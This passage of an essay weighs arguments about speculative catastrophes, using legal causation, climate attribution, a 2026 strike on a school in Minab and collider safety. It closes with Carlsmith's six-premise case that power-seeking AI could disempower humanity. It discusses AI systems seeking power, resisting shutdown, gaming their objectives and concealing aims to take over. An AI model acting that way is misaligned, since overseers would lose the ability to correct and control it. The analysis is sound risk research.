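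- A net might save a child who, through a long series of coincidences, becomes a brutal military leader. Friederich thinks that we can ignore this possibility.

We can sort worries about AI in the same way. A chatbot that gives accurate instructions for making a pathogen to anyone who asks is dangerous regardless of who asks or when. But if one of its answers delays a user who then misses a train, any disaster that follows depends on everything else happening at the time.

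Friederich also gives an exception to his rule. Alice has to catch a boat and comes to a fork in the road, with no signpost and no reason to prefer either road. Her cluelessness is simple, but the link between her choice and catching the boat is insensitive, because only one road leads to the harbour. Friederich calls such cases special and somewhat artificial, since Alice must have no hint about which road is right.

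Still, the fork shows that we need to know which choice leads to which outcome, as well as whether the link is robust. It might matter a great deal which of two companies builds a very powerful AI system first, and an outsider might have no idea which would be safer. Like Alice, she would have good reason to try to find out. Nobody has a similar reason to investigate butterflies, because even if we found out what one flap did, we would learn nothing about the next.

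But sensitivity alone doesn't justify ignoring a danger. In Russian roulette, a slightly different spin of the cylinder can change whether the player dies, so the link between pulling the trigger and dying is sensitive. But with one bullet in six chambers, the probability of death is about one in six however the player spins. When we decide whether to play, what matters is that this probability is insensitive to the details.

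### What would have happened otherwise?

Hájek reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. His doubts about what would have followed from an action nobody took are a problem for any but-for test of distant effects. He thinks the problem remains even under determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature settle everything that happens later, because "If you had gone to the pub" doesn't specify exactly how you would have gone. Perhaps arriving 17 milliseconds after a certain second would have led to descendants who were saints and geniuses, and arriving one millisecond later to descendants who were monsters. Even specifying an exact arrival time would not be enough, because later history also depends on the state of the rest of the world at that moment.

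Knowing which millisecond was the good one wouldn't be much use either, because nobody can time their arrival so precisely. Hájek calls this problem clumsiness and considers it worse than cluelessness.

Claims about AI policy are usually much vaguer than claims about going to the pub. "If governments had slowed down AI in 2023" might refer to any of many possible laws, passed on different dates and enforced in different ways, so probably no single history would have followed.

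Hájek's solution is to compare chances. He describes a Galton board, an upright board on which balls bounce down through rows of pegs into bins. Nobody can predict where a particular ball will land, but many balls together form a bell-shaped pile. Moving the release point to the left moves the pile to the left. Similarly, we can often know that an action shifts the odds in one direction without knowing what the odds were or how far they moved. A driver who waits until after rush hour can expect a shorter journey, even if she can't say how long either journey would take.

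This seems right about traffic, because people have made such journeys many times. It is harder to apply to an event that has never happened, and Hájek admits there are many hard cases.

### How courts shorten the list of causes

Judges have to decide which causes count even when philosophers disagree. In English-speaking countries they usually start with the but-for test. If the defendant's conduct passes, they ask whether it was closely enough connected with the harm to justify liability. American lawyers call this second requirement proximate cause.

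When two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, neither party responsible for a fire is liable under the law's but-for test, because the other fire would have burned the house down anyway. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), the Minnesota Supreme Court avoided this result by approving an instruction that allowed the jury to hold a railway liable if its fire was a "material or substantial element" in the damage.

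Courts also reject some causes that pass the but-for test. In *Berry v. Sugar Notch Borough*, a Pennsylvania case from 1899, a man was driving a streetcar above the legal speed during a storm when a tree fell on it. If he had kept to the limit, he would not have been under the tree when it fell. The court refused to deny him damages from the borough on that ground, because it was pure chance that his speed had brought him to the tree at that moment, and a higher speed might have carried him past it. Lorenz similarly argued that if the flap of a butterfly's wings can help cause a tornado, it can equally well help prevent one.

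Other cases depend on whether anyone could have foreseen the harm. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), railway guards helped a passenger onto a moving train and knocked a package from his arms. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and scales farther along the platform fell on Helen Palsgraf. New York's highest court ruled against her because the guards could not have foreseen any danger to her. The majority held that the railway had therefore breached no duty to her, so it never reached proximate cause. Judge Andrews did discuss proximate cause in his dissent, and he called the law's decision to stop tracing consequences at some point "practical politics".

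The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a widely used summary of American law, limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. In one of its examples, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. Handing her the gun was careless because someone might get shot, so the hunter is not liable for the broken toe, even though she would not have broken it if he had kept the gun.

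These rules exist partly to be fair to defendants, and a harm can be real even if no court would award damages for it. A safety researcher may well want to look for the harms that nobody has foreseen. But a harm is foreseeable only if someone could have said in advance how this kind of conduct leads to this kind of harm, which is close to identifying a pathway. Some recent AI laws also include "foreseeable" in their definitions of catastrophic risk.

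### Attributing heatwaves

Climate scientists have developed a way to measure what one influence contributed to a particular extreme event. They run a climate model many times with the greenhouse gases that people have emitted and many times without them, and count how often a heatwave of a given severity occurs. If its probability is p₁ with the emissions and p₀ without them, then

attributable fraction = 1 − p₀/p₁.

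Suppose emissions raise the yearly probability of such a heatwave from 1% to 4%. The attributable fraction is 1 − 0.01/0.04 = 0.75. In 1,000 years of the warmer climate, we would expect 40 of these heatwaves instead of 10, so 30 of the 40 are extra.

Emissions also change which years have heatwaves, as a butterfly's flap may, so almost every one of the 40 heatwave years would probably have had no heatwave without them. The chance that any one of the heatwaves would not have happened without the emissions is therefore probably higher than 75%.

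The but-for test therefore gives much the same result for a butterfly as for a century of emissions. The attributable fraction distinguishes them, because a wing flap that leaves the probability of a heatwave at 1% has an attributable fraction of 1 − 0.01/0.01 = 0.

A high attributable fraction doesn't always mean a large risk. If something raises the probability of a disaster from one in a billion to one in a million, the fraction is 0.999, well above the heatwave's 0.75, but the risk difference is only about one in a million. The fraction helps explain an event that has happened, but the risk difference is more useful for decisions about the future.

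Stott, Stone and Allen (2004) applied this approach in *Human contribution to the European heatwave of 2003*. They thought that asking whether human influence had caused the heatwave was a badly posed question, because almost any such event might have happened by chance in a climate without human influence. Instead, they chose an average summer temperature that Europe had exceeded in 2003 but in no other year since records began in 1851. They were more than 90% confident that human influence had at least doubled the probability of exceeding it, which means an attributable fraction of at least one half.

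Scientists at first seemed to disagree about what caused the 2010 Russian heatwave. Dole and colleagues (2011) concluded in *Was there a basis for anticipating the 2010 Russian heat wave?* that it was mainly due to natural variability. Rahmstorf and Coumou (2011) estimated in *Increase of extreme events in a warming world* an 80% probability that Moscow's July temperature record would not have occurred without warming. Otto and colleagues (2012) showed in *Reconciling two approaches to attribution of the 2010 Russian heat wave* that both could be right, because natural variability accounted for most of the heatwave's size, while warming had made a heatwave of that size about three times as likely.

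Suppose July temperatures in a city follow a bell curve with an average of 18°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. The probability of a July of at least 22°C is then about 2.3%. If the climate warms by 1°C, it rises to about 6.7%. In a July of exactly 22°C, warming accounts for only one of the four degrees above the old average. But it has nearly tripled the probability of reaching that temperature, so the attributable fraction is about two thirds.

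Aaronson's phrase "central causal role" can be read in the same two ways. After a war between two hostile states, one historian might say that AI explains little about why they fought or how many people died, while another might say that AI had made such a war three times as likely, and both could be right.

Researchers have since extended the method to individual companies. In *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, Quilcaille and colleagues (2025) examined 213 heatwaves between 2000 and 2023 and 180 of the largest fossil fuel and cement producers. Each producer's emissions alone were enough to make possible between 16 and 53 heatwaves, depending on the producer, that would have been virtually impossible in a preindustrial climate. Adding up the results for all 180 producers gives at least 180 × 16 = 2,880 heatwaves, many more than the 213 in the study, because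 the same heatwave counts against many producers. A company can't escape its share of the blame by pointing out that others emitted too, but because the shares overlap, they add up to more than the whole.

Nothing comparable exists for AI catastrophes. Climate models rest on physical equations, and scientists can check them against long records that include many heatwaves, but there are no equations for how governments, companies and armies will respond to advanced AI, and no record of past AI catastrophes to check a model against. People also change their behaviour when they hear a forecast. The baseline is unclear too, because a climate scientist can set greenhouse gases to their preindustrial level, while "a world without advanced AI" could mean many different worlds. Anyone who gives an attributable fraction for AI and a future war is therefore estimating both p₀ and p₁ by judgement.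 Researchers can do better with single steps in a pathway, for example by comparing how people perform a dangerous task with and without an AI system.

### The school in Minab

Aaronson also imagined a headline about who decided to launch the missiles, with "AdvisorBot-4" among the suspects. A 2026 strike has already raised a similar question on a much smaller scale.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI-based military system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that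 its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

All three reported causes could pass the but-for test. The children might have lived if the intelligence had been up to date, if someone had acted on the warnings, or if officers had relied less on AI. But AI might fail the test, because officers working without Maven might have chosen the same target from the same outdated file.

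Whether AI made such a strike more likely is a separate question, and the answer may depend on whether we count the share of strikes that are wrong or the number. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that officers without the system would strike 100 targets a day and get 1 in 100 wrong, and that with it they strike 1,000 and get 1 in 200 wrong. Each strike is then less likely to hit the wrong building, but the number of wrong strikes rises from one a day to five. The company could say that its system makes mistakes less often than people do, a critic could say that it leads to more mistakes, and both would be right. If faster strikes also shortened the war, the total number of wrong strikes over the whole war might not rise.

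It also matters how easily the mistake could happen again. If someone mistyped a coordinate once, the link between the AI system and the deaths would be very sensitive. But if officers who have to approve hundreds of targets a day don't have time to check whether the intelligence is current, other officers could make the same mistake and hit other buildings. That would be a pathway, and an army could block it by requiring a recent image of every target before a strike.

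AI could still be a cause even if a human makes the final decision. Anyone who gives hurried officers a list of recommended targets can foresee that they will sometimes approve one without checking it. To find out whether this happened in Minab, investigators would need to know whether Maven recommended the school, how old Maven's information was, and how long anyone spent reviewing the recommendation. They would also need to know how many mistaken strikes there were in comparable campaigns without Maven to find out whether it makes such deaths more likely in general.

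## When is a mere possibility a reason to act?

Investigators can look for records of what happened in Minab, but there are no such records for a technology that does not exist yet, so people who disagree about one tend to argue about what it could do. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson examined such arguments about nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small structures. Opponents warned that tiny self-copying machines might replace the human race, while enthusiasts hoped for devices that would travel through the blood and clear blocked arteries. Nobody knew whether engineers could build either. Hansson observed that each side saw how uncertain the other's predictions were but played down the uncertainty of its own.

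He used the term "mere possibility argument" for an argument that draws a practical conclusion only from the fact that something could happen. The negative version goes:

1. A can lead to B.
2. B would be bad.
3. Therefore we should not do A.

In the positive version B would be good, so we should do A.

Anyone can construct any number of these arguments, because almost any action or inaction might set off a conflict that ends in war. Hansson thinks we should usually ignore such a danger unless we have some reason to find it more credible for one option than for another. Otherwise we may consider only the possibilities that somebody happens to mention, or only those that suit what we already believe.

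But Hansson does not reject every mere possibility argument. He imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns him that it could be loaded. He should obviously listen, even though there is no reason to believe that it is loaded.

Hansson contrasts the pistol case with a demand to stop research on drug-carrying nanodevices because they might prove toxic years later. That argument is much weaker, since the devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments do, and the pistol offers no comparable benefit. The pistol also differs from the email that might lead to war, because everyone knows how a loaded pistol kills, and it won't fire if no one pulls the trigger.

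### Two tests

Hansson's test of alternative effects consists in looking for an opposite outcome that the same action could have. An argument against A fails this test if two things are true:

- A could also lead to some other outcome, B′, which is no less plausible than B.
- Bringing about B′ is at least as important as avoiding B.

If the two outcomes are equally important, the arguments strictly only cancel out, and we have no reason either for or against A.

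One of Hansson's examples is the fear that armies will attack each other with flying robots the size of insects. If engineers can build such robots, armies can also use them to gather intelligence, and rivals who know more about each other may be less likely to fight. A critic could reply that terrorists might use the robots too, and a defender could answer that the robots would make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson doesn't settle this dispute. He values the test because it makes both sides examine their assumptions, such as the critic's assumption that better weapons make wars more likely or more destructive.

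The test of alternative causes compares doing A with not doing it. An argument that A might lead to a bad outcome B fails if B, or something equally bad, is at least as plausible without A. Some people worried about a "nano divide" between people with and without access to nanotechnology. Hansson replies that any useful new technology will probably create a divide, including whatever would get the money instead. The test also applies to hoped-for benefits. Nanotechnology might provide a cheap way to remove salt from seawater, but so might biotechnology. Without at least an outline of how it would work, this hope is no reason to fund one over the other.

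The result of the second test depends on the alternative. If a government is choosing between nanotechnology and biotechnology, the nano divide gives it no reason to prefer either, but the worry may matter a great deal if the government is deciding how to share the gains from all new technologies.

Hansson's phrase "no less plausible" also covers cases in which we can't tell which outcome is more plausible. Greaves would deny that being unable to tell is enough to make the outcomes cancel when there are real reasons on both sides. Hansson partly avoids the problem by restricting his tests to cases where we know nothing about the probabilities. In a dialogue he invents, a smoker hears that cigarettes can kill him and answers that eggs, meat and milk can too. The other speaker then says that about half of smokers die prematurely because they smoke. This is no longer a mere possibility argument,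 and pointing to another possibility doesn't answer it.

### Three claims about AI

"AI could start a war" fails both tests. AI might also prevent a war, perhaps by giving rivals better information about each other, and wars start without AI. To pass, the claim needs a more specific action and a mechanism. Suppose an army lets an AI system that detects missile launches order a counter-strike without waiting for an officer. A false alarm could then start a war before anyone had time to discover the mistake. The benefits of better intelligence don't cancel this danger, because the army can use AI to gather intelligence without letting it order strikes. The claim must also include a reason to think that waiting for an officer was safer, such as the officer's chance to doubt the alarm.

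The claim that AI could widen inequality repeats the nano divide argument with a different technology. AI might also narrow inequality by making tutoring or medical advice cheap, and many other inventions could widen it. Singling out AI requires naming a feature that other technologies lack. One candidate is that AI might eventually do nearly all paid work more cheaply than people can. Earlier machines took over some kinds of work but left people other kinds to do. If AI left them almost none, most income might go to whoever owned the machines, and cheap tutoring would not replace the lost wages. This may not happen, but evidence about jobs and wages could support or undermine the claim.

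"AI could help a novice make a pathogen" is more specific from the start, because it names a kind of person, a task and a kind of help. AI could also help scientists make vaccines, but a developer may be able to block one kind of help and keep the other. The test of alternative causes is harder to pass. A novice can already read textbooks and search the web, so the relevant risk is the marginal risk, meaning the risk a technology adds to what existing tools make possible. The claim therefore has to add that novices get further with AI than with those tools, which researchers can test, and that AI helps with whatever was stopping them. Better explanations of scientific papers won't make much difference to someone held back by a lack of laboratory skill.

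A more specific claim usually leads to a more specific remedy. The danger of an automatic counter-strike is a reason to keep an officer in charge of the missiles, but it has no bearing on whether hospitals should use AI to read X-rays.

### Is it AI that people fear, or change?

The economist Robin Hanson (not Hansson) has in effect applied the test of alternative causes to the fear that AIs will have values very different from ours. In his 2023 blog post *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he argued that our human descendants were never going to share our values either. Cultures are very flexible, and over the past 100,000 years they have changed roughly as fast as technology and the economy. He expects both to change more than fifty times faster within the next century or so. We might then live alongside people who have very different values and more power than we do.

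In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) uses this argument against Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He summarises their case as saying that how we train an AI tells us little about what it will want once it is far more powerful, and that it would kill us to get most of the things it might want. But selection and training also shape our descendants, so the same reasoning would show that any future people who differ from us will kill anyone weaker than themselves. He thinks an argument with this conclusion proves far too much.

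A reader of *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* objected that random changes to an engine's blueprint will ruin the engine, but a knowledgeable engineer can change the design without ruining it. On this view, people who care about the things we value protect them by deliberately passing them on. Robin Hanson could answer that nobody designs cultural change either.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a fuller reply in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, a 2024 essay on the earlier version of the argument. He separates the fear that AIs will kill people or seize power from the fear that they will create a future with nothing of value in it. If Robin Hanson is right that future humans will have values that would horrify us even after full reflection, Carlsmith thinks this would be a reason to try to influence human values too, rather than to worry less about AI. He does share some of the discomfort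 about controlling later generations.

Robin Hanson expects AIs to behave much like people, because companies will design them for jobs that people do now and the law will constrain them. Joe Carlsmith replies that an AI trained to fit into the human economy need not have human values, and that laws may stop protecting people once AIs hold most of the physical power.

We also have some evidence about human descendants, since young adults have always been stronger than their elderly parents but have seldom killed them. We have no comparable record for powerful AIs. The human record comes from times of slower change, however, and Robin Hanson warns that older generations could not count on a peaceful retirement if a decade brought as much cultural change as a thousand years do now.

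Still, Hanson's argument works against anyone whose only complaint is that the future will be different. People who think AIs are more likely than our descendants to kill us need evidence that the two differ. *Problems with Robin Hanson’s Quillette Article On AI*, a response to another of his essays, cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved in ways the company plainly had not wanted. This is some evidence that developers can't fully control what training produces, but the chatbot's behavior was far less serious than killing people.

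### Two dangers that physicists could calculate

Hansson (2011) later made his two tests part of a longer procedure in *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies*. He recommends first looking for possibilities that point in different directions, then asking scientists to make them more specific or refute them, and then applying the two tests. The next step is to judge how serious the remaining possibilities are, giving weight to whether they are new, whether they have limits in space and time, and whether they disturb complex systems. The final step is to look for a decision that we could defend in hindsight.

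Scientists can sometimes assess a danger very well if someone has named a mechanism. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, describe a danger that Edward Teller raised in 1942, when he and other physicists were discussing the atomic bomb. The heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would release energy and heat more air, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe estimated that this was very unlikely. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not call it impossible before they tested the first bomb in July 1945.

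In 1946 Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in a secret Los Alamos report. The reaction can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot air loses it as radiation. Where they were uncertain, they chose the assumption that made the danger look greater, and they still found that the losses always exceeded the gains. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the "safety factor", fell as the temperature rose. Its lowest value was about 1.6, according to the abstract quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* They still wanted further work, because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In the 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge measured the reaction and found it less likely than the report had assumed.

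Bethe (1946) called public concern about such chain reactions "very well taken" and thought the question needed detailed examination. Nobody could examine in such detail whether the email might lead to war, because there is nothing to calculate.

Particle colliders, which smash particles together at close to the speed of light, raised similar fears. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) discusses three. A collision might create a black hole that swallows the Earth, or a "strangelet", a clump of hypothetical matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. It might also tip empty space into a different state in which nothing could live. The usual reply is that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe, many at much higher energies, without destroying the Moon or the stars.

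Physicists used a version of this argument to put the risk of a strangelet disaster at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State at less than two in a billion per year. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument. Even if such disasters were common, everyone alive to think about the question would be on a planet that had escaped them, so the Earth's survival is not enough to show that they are rare. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year.

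### What if the safety argument is wrong?

The original estimate turned out to be too high, but the flaw might have hidden a danger. Ord and colleagues point out that when physicists calculate the probability of a catastrophe, their figure assumes that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means "the argument is sound", the probability we want is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

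Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion. We think there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. Then

P(X) ≈ 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

One chance in a thousand of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Experts make mistakes even when they know lives are at stake. American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese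 fisherman.

The same problem affects extremely small estimates. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. If the reasoning behind that figure has even a one-in-a-trillion chance of being wrong, the total risk can be that low only if the chance of disaster given a mistake is below 10⁻²⁸, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that.

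Several independent arguments against a catastrophe are more reassuring than one, because all of them would have to fail for it to happen. Giddings and Mangano (2008) argued that a tiny black hole would evaporate almost at once. If it didn't, it would probably keep its electric charge, and the argument from cosmic rays would apply. If it also lost its charge, it would either take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume the Earth, or be of a kind that would already have destroyed many of the dense stars astronomers can see.

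Ord and colleagues praised this work but thought it should not settle the question. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, P(X | not A) × P(not A) would then have to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 contained a serious error, the chance of disaster given an error would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good argument that it was that low.

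This reasoning can seem to apply even to dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove infallibly that doing so is safe. They reply that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. This is essentially Hansson's test of alternative causes. The formula is useful only once someone has named a danger that passes the test, because otherwise we have no reason to think that a mistake in the safety argument would make the action riskier than the alternative.

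The formula also lowers very high estimates. To take an invented example, suppose someone argues that advanced AI has a 99% chance of killing everyone. If we think there is a 30% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 5% risk of extinction if it is, the overall probability is 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 ≈ 0.71. Anyone who uses the possibility of error to question a low estimate has to accept its use against a high one too.

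### How low should the bar be?

According to precautionary principles, a serious threat can justify protective measures before anyone has proved that it is real. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, defends a related rule: the worse a possible disaster, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. In a simple expected-value version, a precaution that costs C is worth taking if it reduces the probability of a harm of size D by more than C/D. If the precaution costs $1 million, the threshold is a reduction of one in a thousand for a harm of $1 billion and one in a million for a harm of $1 trillion.

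The philosopher Huw Price applies his rule to AI by comparing it with spaceflight and aviation. NASA's managers aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 space shuttle flights, while its engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100. Commercial airlines have about one serious accident in 10 million flights. Price suggests the airline rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from a technology that might wipe out humanity.

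If the bar for acting keeps falling as the potential harm grows, it can fall too far. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and says he will otherwise use magic powers to kill a vast number of people. However improbable you think this is, he can name a number large enough to make handing over the wallet seem worthwhile. Price accepts that this worry is reasonable, and says any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people giving the warning. He also thinks the problem is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

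The stranger has given no mechanism, and naming a larger number adds no evidence. You have only slightly more reason to believe that keeping the wallet would lead to the deaths than that handing it over would. That difference still weakens this reply, because his threat may be very slight evidence that he means it, and a large enough number could make even that matter. But a warning about AI that names a mechanism and passes both of Hansson's tests doesn't depend on the size of the harm for its credibility. A warning that claims a high probability must still pass the tests. Price notes that there are leading experts on both sides, and high estimates from some of them don't show whether their reasons are good.

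Price argues that the burden of proof falls on people who want to set the danger aside, because wrongly ignoring it would do so much harm. This is persuasive when the decision is whether to investigate, since research takes few resources compared with what a catastrophe would destroy. It is less persuasive as an argument for halting AI, because a halt could leave people with diseases that AI might have helped to cure. A visitor to an arms factory who picks up a pistol loses nothing by putting it down, so he doesn't need to know how likely it is to be loaded. A government considering a halt would need at least a rough idea of how much the halt would reduce the risk.

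## What steps do the main AI catastrophe arguments name?

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates the probability of one kind of AI catastrophe. It divides the danger into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gives each one a probability. The numbers are out of date, and Carlsmith revised the total about a year later. The premises are still useful because they set out a whole pathway, so critics can point to the step where they think it fails.

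The danger is that people will build AI systems with harmful objectives and then be unable to stop them from taking power. Carlsmith compares this with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but a capable AI system with a goal might also try to spread and resist the people trying to contain it.

A chain of six steps can be less fragile than the chain from an email to a war, which consists of accidents. A system that plans could try another way when one failed, just as someone who misses a train to a wedding takes a bus. The link between its goal and the outcome would therefore survive many small changes in circumstances. This holds only if the system has such a goal and is capable enough to find other ways of reaching it, and much of Carlsmith's argument concerns whether these conditions will be met.

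### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also understand the world well enough to predict the effects of getting more computing power or preventing a shutdown. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, makes plans but lacks the third property because its model of the world contains only a Go board.

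Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems (65%). Carlsmith relied on forecasts of AI progress, including a model by Ajeya Cotra that gave a probability above 65% to "transformative" AI by 2070. Trends in what AI can do, and at what cost, would support or undermine this premise.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%). Many valuable tasks seem to require planning and an understanding of the wider world. Carlsmith's main doubt was that collections of specialised systems might do these tasks just as well. The evidence to look for is whether companies choose systems that plan over narrower tools.
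3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%). Carlsmith expected perfect alignment to be very difficult, but he thought ordinary testing would reveal many problems and that fear of lawsuits and regulation would make companies careful. This premise needs evidence that training produces goals nobody intended and that tests miss them.
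4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%). Carlsmith expected less responsible developers to take the risk and put pressure on the others to follow. He also expected smaller accidents first, which might prompt people to act in time. How companies and governments respond to such accidents is therefore evidence about this premise.
5. The problem will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%). A trillion dollars is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and Carlsmith saw a very big difference between that and losing control of the world. Support for this premise would have to explain why people could not recover after such an obvious warning.
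6. This loss of power will be an existential catastrophe (95%). Carlsmith had not thought about this one very much. It depends partly on ethics, so no experiment could settle it.

Multiplying the six probabilities gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. The running total is 52% after two premises, 21% after three, 14% after four and 5.4% after five. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

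He had never put much trust in the exact figure. It varied from about 1% to 10% depending on his mood, and from about 1% to 40% when he tried low and high values for every premise. Any product of six probabilities is this sensitive. Raising each premise from 70% to 90% raises the result from about 12% to 53%.

The method can also mislead. People seldom give any premise a probability near 100%, so splitting an argument into more premises tends to lower the total whether or not the conclusion is true. When they judge a later premise, they may not fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true. The catastrophe could also happen even if one premise were false. For instance, somebody might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith reworked the argument with three premises instead of six and again got about 5%, though he admitted that he was by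 then used to thinking in terms of the original six.

A story with detailed steps is easier to test than a vague one, but it can't be more probable, because every added detail is another thing that has to happen. Carlsmith described his own picture as "a very specific way things could go", and suspected that visions of this type usually turn out wrong. He also noted that most of the people he discussed it with were already worried about AI.

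### Where the forecasters disagreed

The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) how likely the same premises were. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises* (2023) reports that they gave higher probabilities than he had to the first three premises (80%, 90% and 58%) and much lower ones to the last three (25%, 5% and 40%).

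The superforecasters and Carlsmith gave similar odds of a trillion-dollar disaster caused by power-seeking AI. Their estimates for the first four premises multiply to about 10% and 14%, respectively. But Carlsmith thought such a disaster had a 40% chance of growing into the permanent disempowerment of humanity, while the superforecasters thought 5%. This disagreement is about how well people would respond once the damage had begun, so more evidence that AI systems sometimes seek power would do little to settle it.

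The superforecasters' six medians multiply to 0.2%, but their estimate for the whole argument was 1%. This gap isn't necessarily a mistake, because medians of many people's answers need not fit together the way one consistent person's answers would. But it is a reason not to treat either figure as precise. Carlsmith became somewhat more sceptical of his own view but did not move far towards theirs, partly because their written arguments did not persuade him.

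Readers can still use Carlsmith's numbers to work out how a change in one step would affect the total. Someone who now regards the first two premises as settled, and keeps the other four probabilities, gets 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%. A hypothetical testing law that halved the probability of the fourth premise and changed nothing else would reduce Carlsmith's original total from about 5.1% to about 2.6%. A real law might change several steps at once, but a government with a list of steps can at least ask which of them its policy would make less likely.

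### How much power would an AI system seek?

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, compared the middle of this argument with the evidence available at the time. The review covers two ways a system might acquire the wrong goal. In specification gaming, the system satisfies the literal wording of its objective but defeats the purpose, like a boat-racing program that circled, hitting targets, and never finished the race. In goal misgeneralization, the system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but diverges from it later.

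Hadshar found strong evidence for specification gaming, sparse evidence for goal misgeneralization, and no public example of an AI system seeking power because of a misaligned goal. But nobody had shown that specification gaming would become extreme enough to threaten humanity. Hadshar also interviewed six researchers who worked on existential risk from AI. Several said that experiments accounted for only a small part of their concern and that conceptual arguments mattered more. The experimental evidence has grown a good deal since then.

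The main conceptual argument is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would find the same things useful along the way, such as money, computing power or staying switched on. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people run three claims together under this name:

- Power would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would therefore pursue power.
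- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

Thorstad argues that Carlsmith's conclusion requires the third claim, but that the usual arguments support only the first. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An AI system might likewise have many goals, some of which would limit how it pursued the others.

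The term "misaligned" is also too broad to support the argument by itself. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned in the usual sense, but it would be very unlikely to overthrow anyone. Thorstad grants that developers will probably build systems whose goals are a little wrong, but he sees no good argument that those goals will be wrong enough to make the loss of human control seem an acceptable tradeoff. He doesn't think mathematical results have supplied that argument either. The theorem he examines most closely, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, aims to show that under most possible goals an agent gains power by keeping its options open, which is far less than taking over the world.

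Some of Thorstad's evidence is weaker than his distinctions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he called far from the best available, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal shows that the model can recognise the plan as wrong, but it shows less about what a more powerful system would do. Thorstad also points out that a system aiming to disempower humanity would have no reason to admit it.

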